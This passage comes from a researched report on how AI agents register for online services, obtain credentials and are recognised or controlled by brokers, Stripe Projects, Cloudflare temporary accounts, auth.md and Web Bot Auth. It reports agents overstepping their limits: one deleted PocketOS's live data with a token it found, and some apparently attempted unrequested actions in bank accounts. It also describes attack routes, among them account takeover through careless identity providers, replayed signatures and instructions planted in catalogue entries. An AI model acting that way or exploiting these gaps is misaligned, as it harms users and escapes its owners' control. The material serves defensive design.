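2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside the money or quota.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker places the order.
4. **Quarantine.** The new password goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
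5. **Resolve.** The broker asks the database company what the password really permits.
6. **Activate.** The broker compares the answer with the task's limits and with everything else the agent already has. If it all fits, the agent receives a handle, a reference that it can use only through the broker.

If the database company can't say whether the password permits deletion, the broker assumes the password gives the broadest access consistent with the company's evidence. If there is no reliable limit on that access, the broker keeps the password in the vault. It checks again at each use and issues a permit that works once.

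The comparison in the last step covers combinations of permissions. A policy might let an agent read customer records or publish to the web, but not both, because an agent with both permissions could publish the records. Signing up under another alias or getting a refund doesn't reset a limit. An old credential counts towards the limit until there is proof that nobody can use it any more.

### What the tests cover

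Zhu and Wang tested a reference version on 60 constructed cases, covering paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. It accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separately written checking program gave the same result in every case.

Zhu and Wang also ran six simpler checks, each of which used only part of the evidence, such as the amount or the OAuth scope. These accepted all 60 cases, including the 40 unsafe ones. But the cases were built to pass those checks, so the result illustrates the proof and isn't a failure rate for real payment or OAuth systems. The full check rejected all 40 unsafe cases, but even if those had been a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

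Another test used parts of two coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to start containers (small isolated environments for running software) on a local machine. Both safe sequences finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start. No AI model chose the actions, and the experiments involved no real payments, online accounts or cloud provider. The decisions for a full sequence took a median of about two milliseconds on a laptop-class Apple chip, excluding time for storage, networks and the provider's own work.

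Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, but the proofs depend on eleven assumptions, some of them demanding. Every purchase, new credential and protected use must pass through the broker. The provider's evidence must be authentic and complete enough to show what a credential permits. The broker must recognize when two accounts belong to the same person, and the provider must be able to report what happened to an order after a timeout.

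The booking site fails the first of these because the agent can read a new API key on the hosting company's page before any broker could quarantine it. To support this design, the hosting company could create keys in a disabled state and activate them only after a separate check. It would also need to publish what each key permits in machine-readable form.

Few public standards supply that information today. The paper checks 32 pieces of published material, including specifications for agent payments and tool connections, for 39 facts each. In 1,230 of the 1,248 checks, the fact was missing. This is partly because the specifications serve other purposes, but it shows how much providers would have to add.

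### AWS's separate permission to pass a role

AWS has had a narrower version of this control for years. An AWS role is a named set of permissions that a service can take on. A customer who starts a virtual machine can attach a role to it, which gives programs on the machine the role's permissions. AWS requires the customer to have a separate permission, called PassRole, to attach the role. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* lists the same permission for attaching a role to a machine later.

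AWS explains the risk with a user called Alice, who isn't allowed to use the company's file storage. If Alice could start a job and pass it a role that has access to the storage, the job could read or change the files for her. An administrator can prevent this by listing the roles Alice may pass and the services that may receive them. Alice usually passes a role only once, when she sets up the service, and the service can keep using it.

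PassRole would stop the first of Zhu and Wang's cases if the machine's administrator rights came from a role the agent wasn't allowed to pass. It wouldn't limit the number of free workers or cancel a credential after a refund. AWS checks this permission before it creates the machine, whereas Zhu and Wang's broker inspects the result. The two checks can be used together, and Zhu and Wang would have the broker treat a decision like AWS's as one piece of evidence.

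The control depends on how carefully the administrator writes the list. AWS advises against a wildcard that covers every role, because it could give a user unintended permissions. Some default roles are also exempt. For example, if a user creates a group of automatically scaled machines without naming a role, AWS uses its own default role for that service and doesn't require PassRole.

Passing a role does not produce its own log entry. To find out which role an agent attached, an administrator has to look up the log entry for the resource that received it.

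## Letting agents register without a sign-up form

The agent opened the shop's hosting account through a sign-up page made for people, and the hosting company learned almost nothing about who was filling it in. Since April 2026, companies have begun to let agents create accounts directly with a few commands or API calls. The service can then tell from the start that software is registering, and can decide what the software may do before a person confirms anything. The main designs differ in who vouches for the user and how soon a person has to act.

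### Stripe Projects

Stripe, the online payments company, already has its customers' identities and card details. Its Stripe Projects tool uses both to open accounts at other companies. Cloudflare (2026) designed the underlying protocol with Stripe, and announced on April 30 that agents could use it to open a Cloudflare account, buy a domain and deploy a site. The agent works from a command line instead of a web page:

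1. The owner signs in to Stripe, and the agent starts a project.
2. The agent requests the catalogue, a machine-readable list of services, and picks what the site needs.
3. Stripe tells the chosen service who the user is.
4. If no account at the service uses the owner's email address, the service creates one. If an account exists, the owner goes through an ordinary OAuth flow and approves access to it.
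5. The service returns credentials, such as an API token, to Stripe's tool, which stores them where the agent can use them.
6. For a paid plan, Stripe also sends a payment token. The service can charge the owner with it, and the agent never receives the card number.

As with the "Continue with Google" button, the service learns who the user is but not whether the user wanted the account. The agent chooses from the catalogue, and the user may never have heard of the company it picks. Stripe instructs agents not to send users to sign up by hand for services in the catalogue.

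According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*, people still have to sign in to Stripe, accept terms, set up billing and decide which code changes to merge. Cloudflare requires a human to accept its terms of service. But an option in Stripe's tool, --accept-tos, weakens this requirement by accepting a service's terms without prompting anyone. Stripe lists the option among the settings for scripts and agents.

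By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month at any one service. Prisma, a database company in the catalogue, explains that Stripe enforces the limit through the payment token. The limit covers extra usage charges as well as the price of the plan, so a busy month can't push the bill past it. But if the booking site uses a different company for each of hosting, the database and the domain, the total could reach $300 a month. An owner who wants to spend no more than $100 altogether has to set three smaller limits, such as $40, $40 and $20.

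A spending limit does little to prevent cheap mistakes. InfoQ quotes a viewer of Cloudflare's demonstration video who noticed that the prompt asked for superseal.club and the agent took superseal.cc. It also quotes Patrick Hughes, a developer, who warns that purchases like domains "do not unwind". The shop owner should approve the exact domain name before the agent buys it.

Other commenters worried about lock-in. One recalled that Fly.io, a hosting company, used to create accounts at the monitoring company Sentry that customers could reach only through Fly.io. Stripe says its tool creates everything in accounts the user owns. A service that joins can make sure of this by giving the owner a way to sign in without Stripe.

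The connection between Stripe and a service lasts until the owner removes it, so it belongs on the list of standing access. Stripe's tool also writes the credentials in plain text to a file in the project folder, where they stay after the agent removes the service. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live data had found its token in a file on the user's machine. Stripe has added some protection against such accidents. Banna says in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents now work by default in a separate development environment with its own credentials.

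Other platforms can take Stripe's place in this arrangement. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to vouch for them and open accounts for them. Stripe is also testing an interface that lets other platforms offer its catalogue. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* sets stricter rules for this interface than those for the command-line tool. The platform must get a person's fresh approval for every change, and must ask again if the price or terms have changed since. It must not let an agent call the interface directly. Stripe also tells platforms to treat the catalogue's descriptions as untrusted, because a company could put instructions to the agent in its own entry.

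### Cloudflare's temporary accounts

Cloudflare (2026) launched temporary accounts on June 19. Here nobody vouches for the user at first. The agent puts a site online in an account that has no owner, and a person then has an hour to take it over. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, describe how this works with Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool:

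1. The agent runs the ordinary deploy command. Wrangler finds no login and prints a message about an option called --temporary.
2. The agent runs the command again with that option, and Cloudflare creates an account.
3. Wrangler receives an API token and a claim link, and deploys the site to an address on workers.dev, a domain that Cloudflare's customers share.
4. The agent opens the site, checks it and deploys corrections as often as it needs to.
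5. The agent gives the claim link to the owner, who signs in to Cloudflare or creates an account there, and takes over the site and its database.

The message in the first step matters because most models have never encountered the new option. The agent learns about it when the command fails, so the owner doesn't need to know about it either.

In the claim step, the user signs in and takes ownership of the temporary account. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* warns that the user must finish this step within 60 minutes, not just open the link, or Cloudflare will delete the account and everything in it. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* (2026) points out that this limits the risks from abandoned sites. But the deadline is awkward for an agent that works while its user is asleep, because a booking site deployed at 2 a.m. would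 be deleted by 3 a.m., along with any bookings in its database.

Before creating an account, Cloudflare makes Wrangler solve a computational puzzle. The sample puzzle in its documentation is a chain of 16 million hashes, divided into 8,000 segments of 2,000. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. Each hash in the chain takes the previous one as its input, so a computer can't split a single chain among several processors. Wrangler sends back every 2,000th result, and Cloudflare can check any segment by repeating only its 2,000 hashes.

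Solving one puzzle causes a short delay. Someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would have to compute 160 billion hashes, though they could run many chains in parallel. Cloudflare also limits how quickly people can create accounts. The puzzle discourages bulk registration but, unlike a CAPTCHA, isn't designed to block software, so the shop owner's agent can still register.

A temporary Cloudflare account can have one database of up to 100 megabytes and up to 1,000 static files, and its sites can only use workers.dev addresses. That is enough for a preview of the booking site, but also for a fake login page, and an hour is long enough for such a page to catch some victims. Cloudflare says it runs additional abuse checks but doesn't describe them.

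The claim link should be protected like a password, because anyone who has it can take the account. If the agent posts the link in a shared chat, a stranger could become the owner of the booking site. It also seems possible for an attacker to deploy hostile code to a temporary account and send the shop owner the claim link. If the owner accepted, they would take on the code along with the account. A service that copies this design should show people what an account contains before they claim it.

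Wrangler prints "Continuing means you accept Cloudflare's Terms of Service", and the agent accepts the terms by continuing. Platforms that create temporary accounts through Cloudflare's API face a stricter rule and must get the user's acceptance first.

### How an agent finds and uses auth.md

WorkOS, which sells login software to other businesses, wanted a method that any service could adopt by itself. WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) introduced this method, auth.md, on May 21. The name refers both to a protocol and to a text file that a service publishes on its domain. The file explains in ordinary prose how an agent can register and which scopes it can request. Gruber (2026), in a note thanking WorkOS for sponsoring the blog Daring Fireball, compares it to robots.txt, which websites use to give instructions to search engines' crawlers.

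An agent can also register without having read the file. WorkOS's *For apps*, the current guide for services, describes how the agent finds its way:

1. The agent calls the service's API without a credential. The service refuses with the standard "401 Unauthorized" error and includes the address of a metadata document.
2. The document lists the API's scopes and gives the address of the authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
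3. The authorization server has its own metadata document, with a block called agent_auth. This block gives the registration address and the methods the service accepts.

Each method uses one of two flows. In the agent-verified flow, the agent provider vouches for the user. In the user-claimed flow, the user confirms the registration at the service.

### The agent-verified flow and ID-JAG

The agent provider vouches for the user with an identity assertion in a format called ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant). The format is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A JWT is a small, digitally signed package of data, and anyone with the signer's public key can detect changes to it.

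Suppose the database company for the booking site accepted ID-JAGs. Following that guide and WorkOS's *For agent providers*, registration would go like this:

1. The agent asks the owner for permission to identify them to the database company.
2. The agent provider signs an ID-JAG that names the provider, the user and the database company. It includes a verified email address or phone number, a unique identifier and the time when the user last signed in at the provider. It expires after five minutes.
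3. The agent sends the ID-JAG to the database company's registration address.
4. The company looks for the provider on its list of trusted providers, fetches the provider's public keys and checks the signature. It also checks the other details, including the expiry time.
5. The company finds the user's account or creates one.
6. The company returns an assertion of its own, which the agent exchanges for an access token.

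Naming the recipient prevents one service from using an ID-JAG to pose as the user at another. If the database company forwarded the shop owner's ID-JAG to the hosting company, the hosting company would see the wrong recipient and refuse it. A service also remembers the unique identifiers of recent ID-JAGs, so it can refuse a stolen copy of one that has already been used.

Requiring a recent sign-in could cause trouble for always-on agents. By default, the service rejects an ID-JAG if the user last signed in at the agent provider more than an hour ago. If the user signed in at six in the evening and the agent tried to register at midnight, the service would refuse until the user signed in again. After registration, the agent can use the service's own assertion to get new access tokens until the assertion expires.

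### Why a matching email address isn't enough

When an ID-JAG arrives, the service has to work out which account it refers to. WorkOS recommends first looking for an account already linked to this user at this provider. If there is one, the service uses it. If there is none, and no account has the same verified email address or phone number, the service can create a new account or refuse.

Registration is dangerous when an account with the same email address already exists but is not linked. WorkOS requires a step-up in this case, meaning an extra confirmation or a fresh login before a sensitive action. The service must never link the account silently.

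Suppose the code host trusted a dozen agent providers, and one of them marked email addresses as verified without checking them. An attacker could open an account with that provider using the shop owner's email address and ask its agent to register at the code host. The provider would sign a genuine ID-JAG, which would pass every technical check. If the code host matched accounts by email alone, it would give the attacker a token for the owner's account. If that token included permission to write code, the attacker could then change the live booking site.

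The owner could lose the account this way even if they had never used the careless provider. A criminal who stole a trusted provider's signing key would need only an account's email address to take over that account on the code host, as long as it wasn't yet linked to that provider.

With a step-up, the code host responds to the ID-JAG with a refusal, a link and a six-digit code. Someone has to open the link, sign in as the owner and enter the code. The attacker can't sign in, so the attack fails. The code host can also apply its usual login rules at this point, such as requiring a second factor. It should show the provider's name from its own list, because a malicious provider would choose a reassuring name.

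The sample code in WorkOS's launch announcement didn't include this safeguard. It checked that the provider had marked the email address as verified, then called a function to find or create the user. A developer who copied the code and wrote that function to match users by email address alone would have left accounts open to takeover.

Step-up still leaves some risks. An attacker could send the shop owner the link and code and persuade them to enter the code, so the page should say plainly that an outside agent is asking for access. An agent could also complete the step by itself if its browser is already signed in to the code host, unless the code host requires a second factor that the agent can't reach. After the owner has linked a provider, the service accepts that provider's later ID-JAGs without asking again, so anyone who compromises the provider can reach every account already linked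 to it. A service should therefore keep its list of trusted providers short.

### The user-claimed flow

If a service does not trust the agent's provider, or the provider does not issue ID-JAGs, the service can use the user-claimed flow, which does not involve the provider. The service can choose between two ways to begin this flow.

With an email start, the agent supplies the owner's email address and gets no access until the owner confirms. With an anonymous start, the service immediately gives the agent limited access, perhaps read-only, and the owner can confirm later to unlock the rest. The service sets an expiry date for unclaimed registrations.

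Both lead to the same claim step. The service creates a six-digit code and gives it to the agent with a link. The agent shows the code and link to the owner, who signs in to the service and types the code on the service's own page. The agent keeps asking the service whether the owner has finished until it receives an access token. The service also checks that the person who signed in has the email address recorded for the registration. Without that check, someone who intercepted the code could attach the agent to their own account.

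A six-digit code has only a million possible values. An attacker who could try 1,000 codes a second for ten minutes would have a 60% chance of finding the right one. If the service allows only five attempts, the chance falls to one in 200,000. WorkOS therefore recommends tightly limiting attempts and having the code expire within ten minutes.

The code went in the other direction in the first version, of which WorkOS's *auth.md* is a snapshot. The service emailed the user a link to a page showing the code, and the user read the code back to the agent. An agent with access to the user's mailbox could have opened the link and read the code without the user, much as it can handle an ordinary confirmation email. The current version sends no code by email and requires a login. This is a clear improvement for an existing account with a second factor, but it helps less with a new account, because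 an agent that can read the mailbox might create the account itself before reaching the claim page.

WorkOS's *Agent Registration* describes yet another process for the hosted product. The user still has to log in, but then sees a code and reads it back to the agent, so a company that buys the product should test the steps it actually gets.

The guide is also inconsistent about what happens to an anonymous agent's old access token after the claim. According to one passage, services should revoke it and issue a new one. According to a later warning, the old token stays valid and gains the new permissions, so anyone who had stolen it would gain them too. The warning is probably left over from the first version, in which the agent kept the same API key and the service changed the key's permissions. Services should revoke the old token. The guide also covers rate limits, log entries and later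 revocation.

### How much of OAuth the protocol still duplicates

A co-author of the ID-JAG draft welcomed WorkOS's choice of that format but criticised the first version of auth.md for duplicating existing parts of OAuth. The IETF draft already defines how to exchange an ID-JAG for an access token at an OAuth server's standard token address. The first version of auth.md instead had agents send the ID-JAG to a special address in a special format. It also defined its own revocation address and its own names for errors that OAuth already covers.

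The critic was concerned about the work of maintaining two systems. A service that already runs OAuth can use tested software to issue, check and revoke tokens. Each custom address needs its own code and security reviews, and a temporary workaround can easily become permanent. The critic accepted that account creation might need its own address, but wanted the service to issue every token from the standard token address.

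WorkOS has since moved much of the protocol in this direction:

| Job | First version, May 2026 | Current guide |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the agent | Custom address, /agent/auth | Custom address, /agent/identity |
| Issuing an access token | The same custom address | Standard address, /oauth2/token |
| Collecting a token after the claim | Custom address | Standard address, but with a request type that WorkOS defined |
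| Revoking access | Custom address | Standard address for one token; standard event messages when a provider withdraws a registration |
| Registering with only an email address | A kind of identity assertion | A separate method, service_auth |

The custom registration address no longer issues credentials, which resolves the most important part of the criticism. But an agent with an ID-JAG still has to obtain the service's own assertion before it can go to the token address. Many custom error names also remain, such as "replay_detected" where OAuth would use "invalid_grant".

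WorkOS's *How an MCP client should tell your OAuth server who it is* (2026) defends the extra assertion by saying that it lets a service change an agent's permissions when a person claims the agent. That is a good reason in the anonymous case, where the agent has no ID-JAG. It's less convincing in the agent-verified flow, where the agent already has an ID-JAG, a signed statement that a standard token address could accept once the account exists.

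The critic also pointed out that an agent has no standard way to find out which agent providers a service trusts. WorkOS's sample metadata still has no field for this. It shows that a service accepts ID-JAGs but not from which providers, so an agent may have to send one to find out.

### Who has adopted these methods

Stripe Projects has grown quickly. Banna counted 49 participating companies in June, and Stripe now lists more than 60, including Vercel, Railway, Supabase and WordPress.com. Companies that want to join have to contact Stripe, which gives priority to widely used ones and is still developing the specification with them.

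Cloudflare doesn't yet support agent registration through the auth.md protocol, according to *auth.md*, the file on its own domain. In that file, Cloudflare tells agents not to attempt it and directs them to its existing login methods and temporary accounts. Gruber's sponsored note in June had said that Cloudflare, Firecrawl and Resend had already adopted the protocol. The confusion may come from the launch, where Cloudflare took part in a live demonstration, according to WorkOS's *MCP Night 4 recap* (2026).

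Lumar, which makes software for auditing websites, described adoption in late August as "early pilots". It listed Resend, here.now and Ora.ai as live services and found no independent count of the rest. After the first week, WorkOS published a short list of early adopters, most of them small, including NanoGPT and Headless Domains.

The agent-verified flow appears to be the least developed part. Lumar lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the agent providers associated with auth.md, but this doesn't show that either company issues ID-JAGs to outside services. The documentation for WorkOS's own hosted product, which has been available since August, covers anonymous and email registration but not ID-JAG. A service that adopts auth.md today will probably get most of its registrations through the user-claimed flow. The specification will probably also change, because it belongs to one company and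 hasn't reached version 1.0.

A service could use auth.md alongside Client ID Metadata Documents, which identify the software making a request but not the user it's acting for. The July 2026 edition of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends this method, in which a program identifies itself with the web address of a document that describes it. It replaces an older method in which each program registered separately with every server. Clerk, another login company, released a test version in August.

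Cloudflare is also testing a way for agents to pay without opening an account. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a system in which an agent pays a small fee in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, each time it uses a service. This is a sensible way to sell a single search or article, but it wouldn't give the bicycle shop a lasting account for its bookings.

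A common standard may still emerge. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reported in November that a new coalition, whose members were not named, was taking agent identity to the IETF.

### Which method suits the booking site

| Method | Who vouches for the user | When a person acts | What the agent can do before that | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
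| Stripe Projects | Stripe | Before the start, to sign in and add a card; then to accept terms, unless the agent skips the prompt | Nothing before the Stripe login | Unwanted accounts and purchases; use of a stolen Stripe login |
| Cloudflare's temporary accounts | Nobody, until the claim | Within 60 minutes | Run a small site and database | Short-lived phishing pages; theft of the claim link |
| auth.md, agent-verified | The agent provider | To give consent, and to sign in at the service if the email address matches an existing account | Nothing | False assertions from a careless or compromised provider |
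| auth.md, email start | The service, through its own login | Before the agent gets access | Nothing | Tricking users into entering a code |
| auth.md, anonymous start | Nobody, until the claim | Any time before the registration expires | Whatever limited actions the service allows | Mass registration to use free resources |

Stripe Projects is the best fit for the finished booking site. It is the only one of these methods that handles payment, and the shop needs a paid domain as well as lasting accounts. Its catalogue covers hosting, databases and domains. The owner would have to sign in to Stripe, add a card, set the three spending limits, read the terms and approve the domain name. The agent would need access to a command line, which a cloud browser alone doesn't provide.

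A temporary account would be useful earlier, while the owner is awake and wants to try the booking page before paying. The agent should fill it with made-up bookings, since Cloudflare may delete them. If the owner claims the account and later uses Stripe Projects with the same email address, Cloudflare will ask for access to the existing account through OAuth instead of creating a second one.

A small hosting company outside Stripe's catalogue could use auth.md to let agents start registration with the user's email address. It wouldn't have to trust any agent provider, and no agent could use its servers before a person had signed in. It would still have to collect payment separately.

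## Telling an agent from its user and from an abuser

Stripe Projects, temporary accounts and auth.md help a service only with the agents that use them. The hosting company in the bicycle shop example has an ordinary sign-up page, which is used by customers, customers' agents and people who want a thousand free accounts. For each visitor, the company's staff want to know whether software is operating the browser, whose software it is, and whether the person named on the form wants the account.

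Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. A fraudster can pay people to open fake accounts by hand. An agent from a reputable provider can misunderstand its user and sign up for the wrong thing. Ruslan Rashitkhanov, a media security specialist at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, told the Moscow city news agency in 2026 that besides detecting an automated login, a service must judge the risk of wrongdoing and whether the user wanted the action.

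| Evidence | Is it automated? | Whose agent is it? | Did the user want this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name the browser gives | Only if the sender is honest | Only if the sender is honest | No evidence |
| Network address | A data centre's address suggests so | Sometimes, if the provider publishes its addresses | No evidence |
| Speed and pattern of clicks | Often, but with errors | Rarely | No evidence |
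| Web Bot Auth signature (explained below) | Almost always | Yes, if the service knows the signer's domain | No evidence |
| Session cookie | No evidence | No evidence | Only that someone signed in as the user |
| Confirmation on a device the agent can't reach | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, for the action shown |

Automation is the easiest of these to investigate and probably matters least to the hosting company, which would gladly sell to an agent whose user wants a website.

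### Names and network addresses

A browser sends its name and version with every request, in a line of text called the User-Agent. Crawlers and some agents put their own names there, but anyone can enter a different one. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a scanner that posed as 32 AI bots, including OpenAI and Claude crawlers, while searching websites for exposed credentials, private keys and cloud configuration files. A site that admitted AI bots by the name in the User-Agent would have let the scanner in.

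Network addresses are harder to fake, and some agent providers publish lists of theirs. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that many providers rent their servers from a cloud platform. The platform publishes the same addresses as its own, so an address does little to identify the company renting it. A provider could buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. A provider could also share a separate secret with each website, but this is impractical for more than a few sites.

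### How Web Bot Auth works

Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, describe a protocol called Web Bot Auth that replaces the claimed name with a digital signature. The signer has two related keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and it publishes the public key so that anyone can check them. If the shop owner's agent used the protocol on the hosting company's sign-up page, the exchange would go like this:

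1. Ahead of time, the agent provider publishes its public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed location on the provider's own domain.
2. When the agent requests the page, its software chooses which parts of the request to sign. These must include the hosting company's domain or the full address of the page, and also the location of the key directory.
3. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and the tag "web-bot-auth". It signs all of this with the private key.
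4. The request goes out with three extra headers, which contain the signature, the list of signed parts and the location of the directory.
5. The hosting company reads the headers. If it doesn't already have the public key, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection.
6. The company checks the signature against the request it received. If anyone has changed a signed part, or the signature has expired, the check fails.
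7. If the check succeeds, the company records the directory's address as the agent's identity. It can then count, admit or block requests from that address.

The company needs no prior relationship with the provider. The provider can replace its keys and keep its identity because the directory's address stays the same.

The expiry time limits how long a thief could reuse a copied signature. In the draft's sample request, the signature lasts 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours.

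A signature that covers only the hosting company's domain is valid for any request to that domain until the signature expires. Someone who copied the headers from an agent's visit to the pricing page could attach them to a request to open an account. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page's path and the HTTP method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form. The protocol recommends signing both but doesn't require it.

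Even those additions don't cover the contents of a form. The email address, the plan and the ticked "I agree" box travel in the body of the request, and the signature covers the body only if the agent adds a digest, a short fingerprint of the contents. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and requiring one would slow it down. That makes sense for a crawler, but an agent that opens accounts should sign the digest. A service can ask for it by refusing the first request and listing the parts it wants signed.

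A service can also catch copied signatures by asking for a nonce, a random value that the agent uses once, and recording the values it has seen. In June, Meunier and Major recommended a nonce in every signature, but the current version of their document leaves the matter to the general standard for signing web requests, so a service that wants nonces has to ask for them.

### Mistakes a service can make when checking

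The most dangerous mistake is to look up a key by its identifier alone. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on their own domain and sends a signed request to the hosting company, which stores the key. The attacker then sends a second request, signed with the same key, but gives OpenAI's directory as the key's location. If the company searches its stored keys by identifier, it will find the attacker's key, confirm the signature and record the visitor as ChatGPT. OpenAI would have no way to notice, because the company never contacted its directory. The protocol therefore requires services to store each key with the address where it was published.

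Fetching the directory has risks because a stranger chooses the address. The company should refuse addresses inside its private network, ignore redirects, and limit the size of the file and the time it waits.

The company also needs to treat a missing key differently from a directory that doesn't load. If the directory loads and the key is gone, the provider has withdrawn the key and the company should stop accepting it. If the directory doesn't load, the company should keep using its stored copy, so that a short outage at one provider doesn't stop it from recognising any of that provider's agents.

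Storing copies of a key directory delays the response to a stolen key. The sample directory in the draft allows services to keep a copy for a day. A service that fetched the directory just before the provider removed a stolen key could accept the thief's signatures for almost another 24 hours, and the protocol gives the provider no way to warn the service sooner.

### What a valid signature proves

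A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a certain address signed parts of a request. If the hosting company already knows that OpenAI owns the address, it can attribute the request to OpenAI's agent. It learns very little from an unfamiliar address, because a dishonest operator can register a domain, publish a key and move to another domain after a complaint. Meunier and Major accept this limitation, since they designed the protocol for honest agents that want services to recognise them.

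The signature doesn't identify the user or the purpose of the visit. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, because any website could then use the key to track them. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets an operator publish a description of itself, including its purpose and how many requests to expect. That could help a service set sensible limits, but the operator writes the description itself, and it doesn't show the hosting company that this particular user wants a booking site.

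Meunier and Major warn that a service can't tell from a missing signature whether a request came from a person or an automated program. Most people's browsers don't sign their requests, and an agent in the user's own browser may not either. When Claude works in the shop owner's regular Chrome, for example, the service may see only the owner's cookie and home network. Some companies also don't want services to recognise their agents. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, refused when Amazon demanded that Perplexity's shopping agent identify itself.

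Web Bot Auth isn't yet a standard, though the draft builds on a general method for signing web requests that is. The working group, also named Web Bot Auth, adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, according to the IETF's history of the document. Adopting a draft means agreeing to work on it, not approving its contents. The new version is intended to become a formal standard, while the June version was only informational. It also requires signed requests to include the directory's location, which the June version only recommended. The draft expires on March 5, 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and details may change before then.

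### Signed agents at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, didn't wait for the working group and introduced a category called "signed agents" in August 2025. Lee, in *The age of agents*, distinguishes them from crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects pages for the company that runs it. A signed agent takes its instructions from an end user, while the company that supplies its browser signs its requests. Cloudflare checks the signatures for the websites behind it and requires the signing companies to follow a policy.

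The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Browserbase and Anchor Browser rent out remote browsers to other developers. If one of those developers built the shop owner's agent, Browserbase's signature would identify Browserbase but not the developer. Web Bot Auth allows several signatures on one request, so both companies could sign, but the hosting company can't assume that both will.

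Cloudflare announced that its enterprise customers would be able to write rules for signed agents as a group. This is convenient, but agents in the group behave very differently. For example, Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from creating accounts, while ChatGPT may create them with approval (see the comparison of sign-up rules). A service that cares about this difference should write separate rules for each signer.

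Website owners should also check how their existing filters treat these agents. Cloudflare gives every visitor a bot score and always gave its own remote browser a score of 1, which marks traffic as automated. A hosting company that blocks all visitors with low scores could turn away an agent whose signature it would have accepted.

### Agents in American bank accounts

Banks have to tell agents from users and abusers to protect people's savings. Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, October 22, 2026) that major US banks were finding third-party AI agents operating in customers' accounts without the banks' approval. Some of the agents seemed to attempt actions their users hadn't asked for, and others contacted call centres.

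Nearly all of this comes from Mills's unnamed sources, who described the agents in the accounts, the attempted actions and Morgan Stanley's decision to block outside agents. The bank executives who called the situation "horrifying" were also anonymous. Mills doesn't say how many agents were involved or how many customers were affected, and doesn't describe any specific loss.

A Chase spokesperson said customers shouldn't give their usernames and passwords to anyone. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* also reports that banks have detected personal agents in accounts.

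Morgan Stanley's denial and the anonymous accounts may both be true. According to Mills, the agents had generally logged in with the customer's details and permission. That breaks most banks' rules, but few customers would call an agent rogue if they had sent it to check their balance. "Unauthorized" here usually means without the bank's permission, though the customer may well have agreed.

The claim about independent actions is harder to assess. A bank can see that an agent tried to move money, but not what the customer wrote in the chat. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell agents apart, or to distinguish an agent the customer authorised from one that got in without permission. If so, the banks' suspicion that some agents exceeded their instructions is mostly a guess, unless customers complained or the agent providers shared their records.

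Difficulty telling good agent traffic from bad appears to be common. A survey by the security company Darwinium, cited in American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*, found that 52% of banks couldn't do it, compared with an average of about 40% across industries. Darwinium sells products for this problem, so it has a reason to emphasise it. The figure for banks may also be higher because they define good traffic more strictly.

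### Accounts that nobody asked for

A bank customer can confirm or deny giving an agent access to their login, but when an agent signs up for a new account, the person named on the form may not know that the account exists. Rashitkhanov described an October 2026 study by Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, on people who use AI automation to manage large numbers of accounts, sometimes for financial fraud. These people also use proxy services, which hide where traffic comes from, and "anti-detect" browsers, which make many accounts on one computer look like separate customers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI 'antidetect' browsers are making scams, fraud, and influence operations harder to spot*, reported that such browsers began as tools for agencies. A marketing agency might have an honest reason to run dozens of clients' accounts from one office.

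A service that examines one sign-up at a time will probably miss this kind of abuse, because the tools are designed to make each account look normal. Comparing accounts gives it a better chance, since hundreds of new customers who share a payment card or have nearly identical websites are suspicious even if every form looks fine. Limits on how quickly accounts can be opened also make the abuse harder.

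Rashitkhanov doubts that AI has made every check obsolete. Filling in a form and uploading a photograph are much easier than proving that a live person is in front of a camera, and he says there is too little public data to claim that criminals are defeating Russian services' biometric checks on a large scale. A live video check is reasonable for a loan but would be excessive for a free hosting account.

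The person whose name is on a false account can suffer more than the service does. The Moscow agency describes an American woman who discovered an account in her name at a payment company. A fraudster had used it to cheat a Facebook buyer out of $1,000. The payment company gave her details to the police, who arrested her, although she had never been able to log in to the account. The agency's report doesn't connect an AI agent with the fraud, but an agent with a list of stolen identities could cause the same trouble for many people. This is a good reason for a service to contact the named person through a channel that the applicant didn't supply, if it has one.

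Comparing accounts works less well when there are few to compare. Someone who wants to harass one person needs far fewer accounts than a fraud business does, and the target may notice the problem before the company that registered the accounts does. Services therefore need an easy way for anyone, including people who aren't customers, to report suspicious accounts.

### Why a good detector still flags many people

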